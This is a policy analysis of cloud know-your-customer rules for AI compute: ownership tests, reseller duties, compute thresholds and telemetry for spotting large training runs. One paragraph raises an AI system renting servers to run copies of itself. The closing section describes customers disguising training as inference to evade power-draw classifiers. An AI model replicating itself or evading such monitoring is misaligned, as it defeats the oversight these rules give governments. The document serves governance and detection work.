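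The Treasury dropped most beneficial ownership reporting requirements in FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025), an interim rule in force since 26 March 2025. Only foreign companies registered to do business in the United States still have to report, and they need not report their American owners.

The change made little direct difference to cloud companies, because the database was never public. Congress opened it to government agencies and, with the customer's consent, to financial institutions, and cloud providers are neither. The indirect loss is larger. A provider could have asked an American company for a copy of the report it had filed, which would have carried some weight because lying in it was a crime. Now that the company doesn't have to file, the provider must take its word or ask for share registers and trust deeds.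 An investigator who gets a Delaware company's name from a provider's records can't look up its owners in the federal database, and Delaware doesn't ask who the owners are when someone forms a company.

### What providers do today

The only direct statement about current practice comes from the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, which told Commerce that providers "rarely, if ever, ask for information about beneficial owners". The coalition opposed the rule and so had a reason to exaggerate the gap between current practice and the proposed duties, but it is probably right. BSA (2024), a software trade association whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, wrote that the checks would likely go "far beyond existing company processes". In the published accounts of their comments, Microsoft, Google and Amazon did not claim to ask ordinary customers who owns them, although that would have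 supported their argument that existing safeguards were enough. No provider appears to publicly describe routine beneficial-ownership checks.

India comes closest to an exception. Since 2022, its computer emergency response team has required cloud companies to record the "ownership pattern" of their customers. The phrase may only mean whether the customer is a partnership or a limited company, in which case a provider could comply by having customers choose from a drop-down menu.

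Providers have some reason to care who owns a customer, because the Treasury's sanctions also cover some companies that are not on its list. Under its 50 per cent rule, American businesses, including cloud providers, may not deal with a company if people on the list together own half or more of it. The Treasury can fine a business that breaks the rule unknowingly. A provider that checks only the customer's name against the list will miss such a company. Commercial data firms sell longer lists that include known subsidiaries, so a provider can look for listed owners without asking the customer anything. It is not public how often providers run these lists against accounts that someone opened with a card in five minutes.

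Commerce has its own version, the Affiliates Rule. It would extend the restrictions on companies on Commerce's lists to any foreign company they own by half or more. These lists include the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. Commerce published the rule on 30 September 2025 and suspended it from 10 November that year, as part of a trade truce in which China suspended its own limits on rare-earth exports. On 9 November 2026 Commerce extended the suspension through 10 January 2027 without changing the rule, according to the law firm Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). Unless Commerce acts again, the rule returns when the suspension ends.

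While the Affiliates Rule was in force, an exporter who knew that a company on one of the lists owned part of a foreign customer, but not how much, had to find out or apply for a licence, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). This instruction is known as Red Flag 29. The law firm Crowell & Moring maintains in *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) that Red Flag 29 still applies during the suspension. That seems inconsistent, since the instruction was introduced as part of the suspended rule, but a cautious exporter might follow it anyway.

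Even if fully in force, Commerce's rule would apply to a cloud company mainly when it exports something, such as servers shipped to a data centre abroad. The Treasury's rule also covers renting out a machine, so it is the one that gives a provider an ongoing reason to ask who owns its customers.

### One start-up and three tests

The following example shows how the tests differ. A start-up headquartered in Singapore wants to rent AI chips from an American provider. A holding company, also headquartered in Singapore, owns 60 per cent of the start-up, and a firm headquartered in China owns the other 40 per cent. One individual, Ms Tan, owns half of the holding company.

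The 25 per cent test applies to individuals. No individual holds shares in the start-up directly, so the provider has to multiply the stakes along each chain of companies. Ms Tan has half of 60 per cent, or 30 per cent, so she meets the test. The draft didn't spell out this method and, unlike the bank rule, lacked the words "directly or indirectly". But it did refer to anyone who "owns or controls" the shares, and the Coalition itself read that as reaching at least one level up.

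If one other person owns the remaining half of the holding company, that person also has 30 per cent of the start-up. If two people split it equally, each has 15 per cent, and the provider does not learn about them.

The Chinese firm owns 40 per cent of the start-up, more than Ms Tan's 30, but it cannot be a beneficial owner because it is not an individual. If the two stakes are multiplied, a person would need to own 62.5 per cent of the firm to hold 25 per cent of the start-up. A person with 51 per cent of the firm would hold only 20.4 per cent, though the provider might argue that a majority shareholder controls the firm's whole stake and therefore counts. If the Chinese state or thousands of small investors own the firm, no individual reaches the threshold under either method. Someone might still count through substantial control, for instance if the investment contract lets the firm's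 chairman appoint the start-up's chief executive. Otherwise the provider could comply fully with the draft by filing a copy of Ms Tan's passport, without recording that a Chinese company owns 40 per cent of its customer.

The 50 per cent rules apply only to companies owned by listed parties, so they don't cover the start-up if neither Ms Tan nor the Chinese firm is on a list. Being Chinese is not a ground for listing. Even if the Chinese firm were on the Entity List, its 40 per cent stake would be too small to bring the start-up under Commerce's rule. But listed owners' stakes are added together, as National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains, so if a second listed company bought 10 per cent of the start-up from the holding company, their combined stake would reach 50 per cent and the restrictions would apply.

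Suppose instead that Ms Tan is on the Treasury's sanctions list. Because she owns half of the holding company, the Treasury treats it as blocked and counts its full 60 per cent stake in the start-up. The start-up is therefore blocked too, although multiplying the stakes gives her only 30 per cent. If she sold one per cent of the holding company and kept 49, the Treasury would count none of its stake, and the start-up could rent computing power. She would still meet the 25 per cent test, with 29.4 per cent of the start-up.

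This step-by-step counting can also miss a majority stake. Suppose the Chinese firm, still on the Entity List, also owned 40 per cent of the holding company. It would then own 64 per cent of the start-up: 40 per cent directly and 24 per cent through the holding company. Commerce's rule would count only the direct 40 per cent, because listed parties own less than half of the holding company.

The ultimate-parent test depends on where the company at the top of the ownership chain has its headquarters. For the start-up, that company is the holding company, its majority owner. Ms Tan is above the holding company, but she is a person and has no headquarters. The holding company is in Singapore, so the test does not cover the start-up. If the holding company moved its head office to Shanghai, the test would cover the start-up, even if the Chinese firm had sold all its shares and Ms Tan had never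 lived in China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), which describes the 2026 remote-access rule, gives no percentage for "ultimate parent", so an exporter might have to consider whether a 40 per cent shareholder that controls the board is the ultimate parent.

| Owner | 25 per cent test | 50 per cent rules | Ultimate-parent headquarters test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms Tan, with half of the holding company | Caught, with 30 per cent | Missed unless she is on a list, in which case the holding company's whole 60 per cent counts | Missed, since she is not a company |
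| Holding company, with 60 per cent | Not an individual, so the provider looks through it | Missed unless it is listed or listed parties own half of it | Examined, but its headquarters is in Singapore |
| Chinese firm, with 40 per cent | Missed, since it is not an individual | Missed even if listed, unless other listed owners add 10 per cent | Missed, since it is not the parent |
| A person behind the Chinese firm | Caught with 62.5 per cent of the firm, or possibly with control of it | Missed even if listed, because the firm's stake is only 40 per cent | Missed |

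The Chinese firm meets none of the three tests, though it is probably the shareholder an official worried about Chinese access to computing would most want to know about. Commerce could have closed this gap in its draft by also asking for every shareholder above 25 per cent, whether a person or a company. The records it expects under the 2026 remote-access rule come closer to this. According to the National Law Review, they should show whether a foreign data centre's customers are "directly or indirectly owned or controlled" by persons related to China. A 40 per cent stake would be hard to leave out of such records.

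### Whether the data exists

The trade associations objected to the ownership requirement for different reasons. CCIA objected because it expected the duty to collect owners' personal information to conflict with state privacy laws and with the European rule that companies should collect no more data than they need. It did not argue that providers would be unable to obtain the information.

BSA objected that providers would have to search for ownership information on all their customers, whatever their size or industry and whether or not they were listed on a stock exchange. This criticism is fair, because a provider learns almost nothing useful by asking who controls a large listed airline, and the bank rule doesn't require banks to ask. Commerce could have copied that exemption without weakening the rule much.

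Microsoft and Amazon did not single out ownership in their 2024 filings, so far as the trade press reported them.

Only the Coalition claimed that the data was unavailable. It told Commerce that companies' ownership information "is not publicly available", that customers regard it as commercially sensitive, and that even for listed companies the public record covers only direct shareholders. It said providers would therefore find the information very hard to get and would then have to verify it, and that keeping it up to date would, "in all likelihood, be practically impossible".

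This is too sweeping as a statement about public records. Since 2016, Britain has published a free online register of the people with significant control of its companies, using a threshold of just over 25 per cent. Singapore's register sells a profile of any local company that includes its shareholders, so a provider could learn for a few dollars that a Chinese firm owns 40 per cent of the start-up. The claim about listed companies is wrong for the United States, where anyone who gains voting power over more than 5 per cent of a listed company's shares must disclose it publicly, even if they hold the shares through other companies.

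Public access to records of who owns and controls companies is often restricted, especially in places people use to hide ownership. Singapore reserves its record of the individuals who ultimately control a company for the authorities. In 2022 the European Union's highest court struck down the rule that opened members' ownership registers to the general public. The British Virgin Islands, a popular place to register holding companies, requires legal entities to file details of their beneficial owners, including where each one usually lives and the nature of their interest or control (BVI Financial Services Commission, 2025), but the public cannot browse the register.

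A provider doesn't need a public register, however, if it can ask the customer. A company that has had to file its owners' names with a government knows who they are and can send the provider the same information. Banks have worked this way since 2018, mostly with a form on which the customer names its owners. Some cloud customers would refuse and take their business elsewhere. The loss of revenue may be serious, but it is a different problem from the data being unavailable.

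The Coalition's argument about verification is stronger. A provider can confirm that Ms Tan exists and that the passport is hers, but it can't easily confirm that she holds her shares for herself rather than for a cousin in Shenzhen or a ministry. Banks can't either, which is why the Treasury lets them rely on the customer's answer. Official registers have the same weakness. For years, Britain's accepted whatever companies entered, and it only began to require identity checks on the people named in November 2025. Asking about ownership will therefore catch people who are careless or unwilling to sign a false statement, but will usually miss a state that has found a willing nominee.

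Commerce's draft gave cloud providers no similar right to rely on the answer. The Coalition complained that, short of demanding non-public records every time, providers had no standard for knowing when they had found all the owners of an American company. Adopting the banks' reliance provision would have removed most of this objection.

The Coalition proposed a much weaker rule. It would exempt services sold mainly to individuals and small businesses. Providers of other services could treat a customer as American if it signed up from an American internet address, and would then not have to ask about its owners. For a foreign company, the provider would have to make two good-faith requests for ownership information around sign-up, and do the same each year. The provider would comply whether or not the company replied, so a company could hide its owners by ignoring the requests.

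## Which customers and sellers the checks cover

The 2024 proposed rule would have required an American provider to identify both a Polish student who rents one small server and a company in Seoul that rents 20,000 AI chips, because both are foreign customers. Egan and Heim wanted providers to investigate the company and mostly leave the student alone. The customer checks in the Microsoft blueprint are for people who use powerful AI models, so they might not apply to the student or the company for renting machines.

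### How providers sort customers now

The student can rent her server at once, but if she asked for a rack of AI chips, the provider would probably refuse. The large providers cap what a new account can rent, and the cap on the most powerful chips is often zero until the customer requests an increase. In the request, the customer specifies the type of machine, the number and the region, and may add a few words about the purpose. The provider then considers whether it has the chips to spare and whether the customer is likely to pay.

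A university in São Paulo that wants 64 AI chips might buy access online or negotiate a contract, depending on how long it needs them. Since 2023, Amazon Web Services has let customers reserve up to several hundred chips for short periods through its website if they pay in advance, so the university might get its chips for two weeks without speaking to anyone. A full year would cost between $1.1 million and $1.7 million, at two or three dollars per chip per hour, and the university would probably negotiate a contract for that.

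The Seoul company has to negotiate with a provider. Egan and Heim explain that developers must request thousands of chips in advance because chips are scarce, that they want the chips connected in one cluster, and that orders this large usually go through a sales team. Providers therefore know about the largest orders before the customer can use the chips, and may already do "something similar to a KYC" to make sure they get paid. Egan and Heim cite no provider's documents for this, but a company could hardly hand over 20,000 chips without planning for it.

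Payment checks don't show whether a customer is dangerous. A security rating would depend on who owns the customer, where its money comes from and what it plans to do, and could put even a tiny account in the top risk category.

The 2024 draft came closer to such a rating. It called for procedures that matched the risk, and its list of factors did not include the amount a customer rents.

### Where each proposal draws the line

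The 2024 proposed rule applied to any foreign person with an account, whatever their country and however small the account. The Bureau of Industry and Security read the definition of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) broadly. Besides servers, the Bureau included content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to their visitors, and proxy services, which relay a customer's traffic so that it seems to come from somewhere else. It excluded domain name registration, because registrars provide no computing.

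The rule covered sellers just as broadly. American resellers had the same duties as providers, though they could adopt their supplier's identification programme by agreement instead of writing their own. The Bureau estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms, a range that suggests it did not know how many sellers it would be regulating. The higher figure includes a core group of 25 providers and all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, but the Bureau acknowledged that most of those resellers probably don't sell cloud services.

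The draft rule did not cover foreign competitors, and the Bureau also excluded the foreign subsidiaries of American providers after commenters objected. Amazon Web Services contracts with European customers through a company in Luxembourg, so the Polish student might not be the customer of an American provider. Commerce could have argued that the Luxembourg company was a foreign reseller of its parent's services, which would have made the parent responsible for the Luxembourg company's checks, but the draft did not include that interpretation.

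Egan and Heim's compute threshold would apply to customers of any nationality, including Americans. In 2023, the providers likely to have enough chips for a customer to reach the threshold were Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Egan and Heim also consider covering companies that train models on their own chips, since a developer rich enough to build a data centre would otherwise avoid the checks.

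They want the government to review the threshold regularly with industry. The government might need to lower it if developers learned to train equally capable models with less compute, and could raise it if society became better at coping with such models.

Their suggested starting point is the compute used to train GPT-4, which outside estimates put at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A provider can convert that into hours of rented time. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in training, so the total comes to about 5.6 million chip-hours. At two or three dollars an hour, that would cost $11 million to $17 million. Chips rarely run at full speed, so a provider that counted this way would start its checks somewhat before a customer reached the starting point.

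The Microsoft blueprint has no such figure for customer checks. The checks depend on whether a customer is using a powerful model, particularly for a "sensitive" purpose, and Microsoft's summary of the proposal doesn't define that word. Microsoft uses the same term for an internal programme, which had reviewed roughly 600 cases by May 2023. A company can judge such cases one at a time, but providers working under a law would need to know beforehand which uses counted.

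### Three customers under each proposal

Under the 2024 draft, the provider would have had to identify the student, though a light check might have been enough. Egan and Heim's thorough checks would not apply to her. Microsoft's approach would cover her only if she used a powerful model, for instance by building a chatbot on one of OpenAI's. OpenAI would then deal with her directly and check her if the use was sensitive, without involving the owner of her server.

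The university would have gone through the same procedure as the student, but the provider would also have had to identify the university's beneficial owners. A public university has no shareholders, so nobody would meet the 25 per cent test, and the provider would have had to decide whether the rector exercises "substantial control". Whether the provider also had to report the university's AI work would have depended on which models Commerce counted as large. The law firm Wilson Sonsini warned in *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued* that a broad definition could require reports on nearly every foreign party training an AI model.

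The university's 64 chips run for about 560,000 chip-hours a year, a tenth of the threshold in the Egan–Heim scheme. Even with newer chips, which are more than twice as fast, the university would need about four years of continuous use to reach it.

The draft had no stricter tier of identity checks for the company in Seoul. The provider had to seek more information about the people behind a business only if the ordinary methods failed or left it unsure who the customer was. A company with good documents could have rented 20,000 chips after much the same checks as the university, though the provider would have had to report any large training run.

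Egan and Heim would treat the company very differently, because it uses 480,000 chip-hours a day and would pass the threshold in under twelve days. They suggest warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold, which would come after about six and nine days. The second warning would leave little more than two days to finish the checks before the provider had to cut the company off, so the provider would need to do them before signing the contract, as Egan and Heim expect for orders of this size.

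The provider would ask a company for proof of incorporation, lists of directors and board members, a tax number, the owners' birth dates and nationalities, and a general description of what the computing is for. It would then compare the answers with a government profile of high-risk customers. Signs of high risk could include a place on a sanctions or export list, unclear funding, a director who currently works with a research institution in a country of concern, large flows of data to or from such a country, and a request for far more compute than leading models need. If the company matched the profile, the provider would report it to the government.

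Microsoft's blueprint treats the Seoul company mainly as a developer. As a customer, the company would have to make sure that its provider's data centre was licensed. It would also have to know its own users if their uses were sensitive.

| Customer | Practice now | 2024 proposed rule | Egan and Heim | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, one small server | Provider confirms email and card automatically | Provider identifies her, perhaps lightly | No thorough check; possibly a light one | Checked only as a user of a powerful model, by whoever gives her access |
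| University, 64 AI chips | Provider approves the capacity; contract likely for a long rental | Provider identifies it and anyone who controls it | The same as for the student | The same as for the student |
| AI company, 20,000 AI chips | Sales team negotiates; finance department checks that it can pay | Provider identifies it and its owners, and reports large training runs | Provider investigates the company, its owners and its purpose, and reports it if high-risk | Developer must use a licensed data centre and know its own users in sensitive cases |

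If the AI company were in San Francisco and had only American owners, the 2024 rule would have required only confirmation of that. Egan and Heim would have it checked exactly like the company in Seoul, because they also worry about dangerous models developed by American companies.

Egan and Heim expect most customers to be far below or far above the threshold, as these three are, but some will be in between. A start-up renting 1,000 chips would cross the threshold after nearly eight months without ever placing an enormous order, and the warnings would be useful to such a customer.

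They also mention a more unusual customer, an AI system that rents machines to run copies of itself. Partly to prevent this, they want providers to make sure whoever rents advanced chips is a legitimate legal entity. But such a system would presumably begin with a small order, which only a light check on every customer would catch.

### Buying through a foreign reseller

Suppose the student rents her server from a hosting firm in Kraków that resells capacity from an American provider. The draft would have required the Kraków firm to check its customers' identities and made the American provider responsible for ensuring that it did. The firm would have needed its own written programme, and would have had to collect the same details and keep the same records as an American provider. It would have had to identify nearly all its customers, because almost none would be US persons.

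The American provider had to notify Commerce before it supplied a new foreign reseller, and file a form about each foreign reseller every year. It also had to keep a copy of the reseller's written programme and hand it over within ten days if Commerce asked. If it received evidence that the reseller was not carrying out the programme, or was not making good-faith efforts to prevent malicious use, it had to take steps to close the reseller's account. If it knew the reseller had not fixed the problem, it had to end the relationship within 30 days.

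BSA told Commerce that American providers "do not have visibility into a reseller's environment" and so cannot judge whether a reseller is acting in good faith. For that reason, it wanted Commerce to remove the duty to close accounts.

BSA is probably right about this, but its argument applies to only part of the draft. A provider can demand a reseller's written programme without seeing the reseller's customers, and it can refuse to supply a reseller that won't send one. The duty to close accounts also began only when the provider received evidence, such as a victim's complaint or a police request. BSA's objection is stronger on good faith, which the draft didn't define. A careful provider would have worried about missing something, because "knowledge" in the draft included awareness of a high probability, and an official could infer that awareness from a provider's deliberate avoidance of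 the facts.

For the annual form, the Kraków firm would have had to give its American supplier the number of its customers, a description of its customer base in foreign countries, and details of each account whose holder it had not verified. The supplier may well compete with the firm for the same customers. Commerce could have avoided this problem by letting resellers file directly.

It is unclear how far down the chain of resellers the duty went. The Bureau's introduction describes a foreign reseller as someone with an account at an American provider, while the draft regulation refers to someone who has opened an account in order to resell, without specifying an American provider. If the Kraków firm sold capacity to a smaller shop, which then rented a server to the student, the shop would be an ordinary customer under the introduction's description, and nobody would have had to identify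 the student. The draft covered anyone who resold "in whole or in part", not just hosting firms, so the Seoul company would have become a reseller if it sublet chips it wasn't using.

Resellers also make a compute threshold harder to apply. If the Kraków firm rented 64 chips to each of 100 universities, its account would pass Egan and Heim's threshold in 36 days, even though nobody was training a large model. Conversely, a developer could split one large project into modest orders from several resellers. Egan and Heim want providers to investigate subletting where relevant and to detect single customers posing as several. They also want providers to share information with one another, but American competition law may restrict that, so they ask the government for guidance on what is allowed.

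The explicit instruction to cover foreign resellers lapsed with Biden's order. But Trump's 2021 order still refers to verifying any foreign "lessee or sub-lessee", which may give Commerce a narrower basis for reaching some of the resellers' customers.

### What industry asked Commerce to leave out

BSA wrote that customer checks could play an important role in the oversight of AI if they concentrated on the most capable models, and it asked Commerce to deal with hacking and AI in separate rules. A joint letter from CCIA (2024) and ten other trade associations, among them the US Chamber of Commerce, also asked Commerce to split the rule. Egan and Heim had suggested combining the two aims in a tiered system, with light checks for everyone and thorough ones above the threshold. Two rules could produce the same tiers if Commerce finished both.

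BSA proposed that the AI reports use the threshold in Biden's order, 10²⁶ operations. CSET (2024), the Georgetown centre where Feldgoise and Dohmen work, had no cloud business to protect and also recommended a compute threshold. Egan and Heim's reasoning supports a threshold, because a provider can measure compute without looking at a customer's data. BSA conceded that a threshold would catch some heavy users who aren't training models and miss some powerful small models.

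They disagree about changing the number. BSA complained that providers could not rely on "predictable benchmarks" if Commerce kept revising its conditions. Egan and Heim think regular revision is essential, and CSET also wanted Commerce to adjust the figure. BSA's 10²⁶ is five times the GPT-4 estimate. Egan and Heim cite a doubling of training compute every six to twelve months, and at that rate compute would grow fivefold in 14 to 28 months. By their standard, 10²⁶ was reasonable in April 2024 but needed to change afterwards.

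The paper's compute threshold is meant to find developers of powerful models, not hackers, so its argument doesn't justify using a compute threshold for all identity checks or exempting the student from the rule altogether.

The joint letter asked Commerce to consider limiting the AI reports to countries of concern, to avoid damaging relations with allies. Japanese and German industry bodies signed it, and their members could have been among the foreign customers affected. Egan and Heim also want to limit the reports, but to high-risk customers above the threshold, so the Seoul company might never appear in one. Ties to a country of concern are only one of their warning signs, and providers would have to report a company with unexplained funding wherever it was based.

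Limiting reports by country would also save providers less work than it seems, because they would still have to find out who owns a customer such as the Singapore start-up before ruling out ties to China.

BSA also asked Commerce to say explicitly that the rule excluded software and platform services, arguing that hackers can do little with predefined software. Many of its members, such as Adobe, Salesforce and Zoom, sell mainly software, so the change would protect them from a broad reading of the rule. The request is reasonable for web email or accounting programs, which Egan and Heim's threshold would not cover anyway.

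BSA's proposed wording went further, though, and would have excluded platforms that customers use mainly for the provider's own tools, even when the provider supplies the underlying computing. Some cloud companies sell such platforms for training AI models, with the customer bringing data and code and the provider assigning the chips. Egan and Heim count compute regardless of what the product is called, so by their reasoning the checks should still cover any platform on which a customer could pass the threshold.

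BSA's last request of this kind was to exempt low-risk foreign governments. The draft already let the Secretary exempt a particular type of customer, but only after finding that it followed good practice for preventing abuse, which is an odd test for a government body such as a tax office. Egan and Heim don't discuss such an exemption. It would make little difference under their scheme, since very few government bodies would rent enough compute to trigger the thorough checks.

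## Recognising large AI training runs

Once a provider has identified the AI company in Seoul, it would still have to work out whether the company is training a large model, because billing records show how much computing power the company has rented but not what the company uses it for.

A model acquires its abilities during training. The developer's software gives the model a batch of examples, usually passages of text, and measures how badly the model predicts them. It then calculates how much each of the model's internal numbers, or weights, contributed to the errors, and adjusts the weights slightly before the next batch. The chips that share this work exchange results constantly, so they need very fast connections. After training, the developer usually refines the model on smaller sets of data, then runs it to answer users' questions. Running a finished model is called inference.

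### What each proposal asked providers to notice

Microsoft suggested in its blueprint that data centre operators could report "substantial uses of compute that are consistent with large training runs", leaving a regulator to find out whether the customer was really training a model. Microsoft did not say how much compute was substantial. It called compute a workable but imperfect measure of a model's abilities, since developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less. It wanted governments to begin with a compute threshold and soon replace it with one based on dangerous capabilities. That might suit a regulator that licenses developers and can demand test results, but a cloud operator, which can count a customer's chips, cannot test its model.

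The 2024 proposed rule was more specific about when to report. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted a report whenever a provider had "knowledge" of a past or future transaction that "could allow" a foreign person to train a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. Knowledge included awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not safely have ignored its own billing records. Billing records cannot show whether a future model will be good at hacking, so the Secretary of Commerce was to issue binding technical conditions and update them as the technology changed. A model that met the conditions would count as potentially dangerous, whatever its developer's purpose.

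The Bureau's wording, "could allow", was broader than Biden's order, which called for a report when a foreign person dealt with a provider "to train" such a model. Read literally, it did not require the provider to find out whether the customer was training a model. A company that rents enough chips to run a popular chatbot could use them to train a large model instead, so its provider would presumably have had to report it. This would have been easier for providers, who could have relied on the size of a customer's order, but the Commerce Department would have received some reports about companies that were not training anything.

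Egan and Heim, whose threshold is only an amount of compute, also wanted providers to watch for use that didn't match what the customer had told them. For example, a customer might claim to be running a finished model when its pattern of use looks like training.

### The numbers in Biden's order

Until the Secretary chose the technical conditions, Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) set temporary ones. The model had to require more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations, such as multiplying two numbers) and be trained on a cluster of linked computers in one data centre. The cluster needed a theoretical maximum speed of 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training. Its machines also had to be "transitively connected" by networks carrying more than 100 gigabits per second, meaning that data could pass between any two machines either directly or through a chain of such connections.

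The first figure is a total amount of computation and the second is a computing speed. A small cluster can reach the total if it runs for long enough, and a large cluster can reach the speed without training a model.

A foreign cloud customer's model counted only if it met both conditions. The order applied the two figures separately to AI developers and the owners of computing clusters. Developers had to report models above 10²⁶ operations whatever cluster they used, and anyone with a cluster above the speed limit had to report it even if it was idle. Developers also had to report models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, above a lower limit of 10²³ operations. The temporary conditions for cloud customers left out this lower limit, perhaps because the legal basis for the cloud reports was an emergency declared over hacking. A foreign company could therefore have rented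 American chips to train a biological model with hundreds of times more compute than the lower limit, without its provider having to report it.

President Trump's revocation of the 2023 order in January 2025 ended the temporary conditions, which had no other legal basis. The 2021 order is still in force, but it deals with identity checks and hacking and sets no threshold for AI training. The 2024 proposed rule is formally pending, but it left the Secretary to set the thresholds. The figure of 10²⁶ operations is now mainly a reference point. BSA asked Commerce to adopt it, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses it to define which models are covered. That law puts duties on developers, not on the companies that rent them chips.

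### How long a large run takes

A provider can convert 10²⁶ operations into chip-hours just as it can convert Egan and Heim's threshold, but a realistic estimate has to allow for the time chips spend waiting for data from memory or from one another. If each H100 achieves 35 per cent of its maximum of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, it performs 3.5 × 10¹⁴ a second, and 10²⁶ operations take about 2.9 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or 79 million chip-hours. At two or three dollars per chip-hour, the customer would pay roughly $160 million to $240 million.

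The table applies the same assumptions to customers of different sizes.

| H100 chips rented | Maximum speed, in operations per second | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations | Fast enough for the order's cluster condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 (the university in São Paulo) | 6.4 × 10¹⁶ | About 141 years | No |
| 1,000 (a start-up) | 10¹⁸ | About 9 years | No |
| 20,000 (the company in Seoul) | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 165 days | No |
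| 60,000 | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 55 days | No |
| 100,000 | 10²⁰ | 33 days | Yes |

The Seoul company could pass 10²⁶ operations in less than six months, but under the temporary conditions its provider would have had nothing to report, because the cluster has only a fifth of the required speed. With chips two and a half times as fast, the company would have needed 40,000 of them to reach that speed.

A cluster of 100,000 chips running at its theoretical maximum speed would perform 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or just under 12 days. If Commerce had kept the temporary figures and read "could allow" strictly, a provider might have had to report any foreign customer that rented such a cluster for two weeks.

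The number of chips needed to meet the speed condition also depended on which length of number the provider used to measure speed. Developers often train with shorter, less precise numbers to save time, and an H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The order counted integer and floating-point operations of any length alike and didn't say which speed to use. A provider that used the 8-bit speed would have put the limit at about 50,000 H100s.

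*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a customer would need about 60,000 H100s for 90 days to reach the order's total, with the chips running at 34 per cent of their maximum speed. At the H100's 16-bit speed, those inputs give about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, so 57 days would be enough. The estimate is still in the right range, but small changes in the assumptions can change the answer considerably.

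A provider can't tell from billing records alone what share of the maximum computing speed its customer achieves. If it assumes full speed, it would estimate that the Seoul company passes 10²⁶ operations after 58 days instead of 165.

A customer's total compute also overstates how much went into training its model, because developers run many experiments before and between the main training runs. Egan and Heim estimate that a developer uses two to four times as much compute in total as in the final training run. A customer that has used 10²⁶ operations may therefore have trained a model with a quarter to half of that.

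### What a provider can see

Heim, Egan and their co-authors interviewed six commercial providers, large and small, between October 2023 and February 2024, and drew on providers' published privacy policies. The table below is based mainly on their account.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | What it suggests about training | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips, and how they connect | Yes, to set up the machines | Tens of thousands of closely connected chips suggest a large run | Hardly |
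| Hours of use | Yes, for billing | Puts an upper limit on the compute used | Hardly |
| Power use | Usually, for maintenance | How hard the chips are working, and possibly at what | Yes, by wasting computing time |
| Network traffic between machines | Usually, for maintenance | Which machines are working on the same job | Yes, by wasting computing time |
| How busy each chip's processor and memory are | Some providers do | Steady activity suggests training, and variable activity suggests inference | Yes, by wasting computing time |
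| Code, data and model settings | No, by design | Would settle the question | Provider doesn't see them |
| Purpose | Only what the customer states | Depends on the customer's honesty | Easily |

The information near the top of the table is the most reliable, because the provider creates it in the course of supplying the machines, but it is also the least specific. A customer with 100,000 chips for two months would get the same bill for one enormous training run, dozens of small ones, or answering users' questions. Heim and colleagues therefore treat the billing total as a ceiling. It can rule out that a customer trained a model above a certain size on the provider's machines, but it cannot confirm that the customer did.

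The middle rows are more informative. According to the interviews, providers often already collect such signals to understand what customers are running and to improve the service. Google, Microsoft and Alibaba have published research based on such data. Some customers, however, rent "bare metal", a whole physical machine on which they install all the software themselves. The provider still controls the network around the machine but has difficulty seeing how busy the chips inside are.

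Providers could in principle identify a large training run by reading the customer's code. Their contracts generally forbid this, except when they need to keep the service running or the law compels them. Heim and colleagues consider it unacceptable to require providers to read customers' code. They hope that confidential computing, which shields a customer's work inside the chip, will eventually let customers prove particular facts about that work, such as which data they trained on, without revealing the rest. In 2024 nobody had fully validated these techniques in commercial use.

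### Telling training from other heavy use

Training and inference run on the same chips and consist largely of the same calculation, multiplying large tables of numbers. Some scientific work, such as simulating the weather, also runs on AI chips. A provider that sees only a large order and busy machines could easily mistake one of these uses for another.

Heim and colleagues expected the largest training runs of 2024 to differ from other work by using tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, exchanging data between the chips in regular patterns, and having little contact with the internet. A chatbot, by contrast, is busiest when its users are awake and constantly exchanges messages with them.

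A provider relying on these differences can mistake inference for training, or training for inference. A company that uses a finished model to summarise millions of archived documents has no users waiting for answers, so it can keep its chips evenly busy for weeks with little internet traffic. In reinforcement learning, a method developers use to refine models, the model generates many answers, software scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the high-scoring ones. Much of that work is inference, although its purpose is training.

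Researchers have tried to separate the categories automatically. They record signals from chips running known jobs and use them to train a classifier, a program that sorts new recordings into categories. Classifiers built in 2022 from the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which contains more than 3,000 jobs, could distinguish between AI jobs with ten different model designs with 95 per cent accuracy. Heim and colleagues report this result but doubt that it would hold on a commercial cloud. Researchers ran most of the jobs, using few kinds of hardware and more uniform software than real customers use. An error rate of 5 per cent may also be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

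A more recent study, *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), tested whether AI training can be recognised from the electricity that a single Nvidia H200 chip draws. The researchers used a Rogowski probe, a coil that senses the current in a wire it surrounds, to take ten million readings a second. Their 930 five-second recordings covered 17 openly available language models and 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy when tested on models that were not in its training data. Training was particularly easy to recognise when the chip was updating the model's weights.

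The same researchers then tried to disguise training as inference, as a customer might, using four methods and making another 680 recordings. A classifier prepared for disguises in general, but not for the one being tested, still caught at least 99 per cent of the training with three of the four methods. It did less well against the remaining method, which a determined customer would presumably choose.

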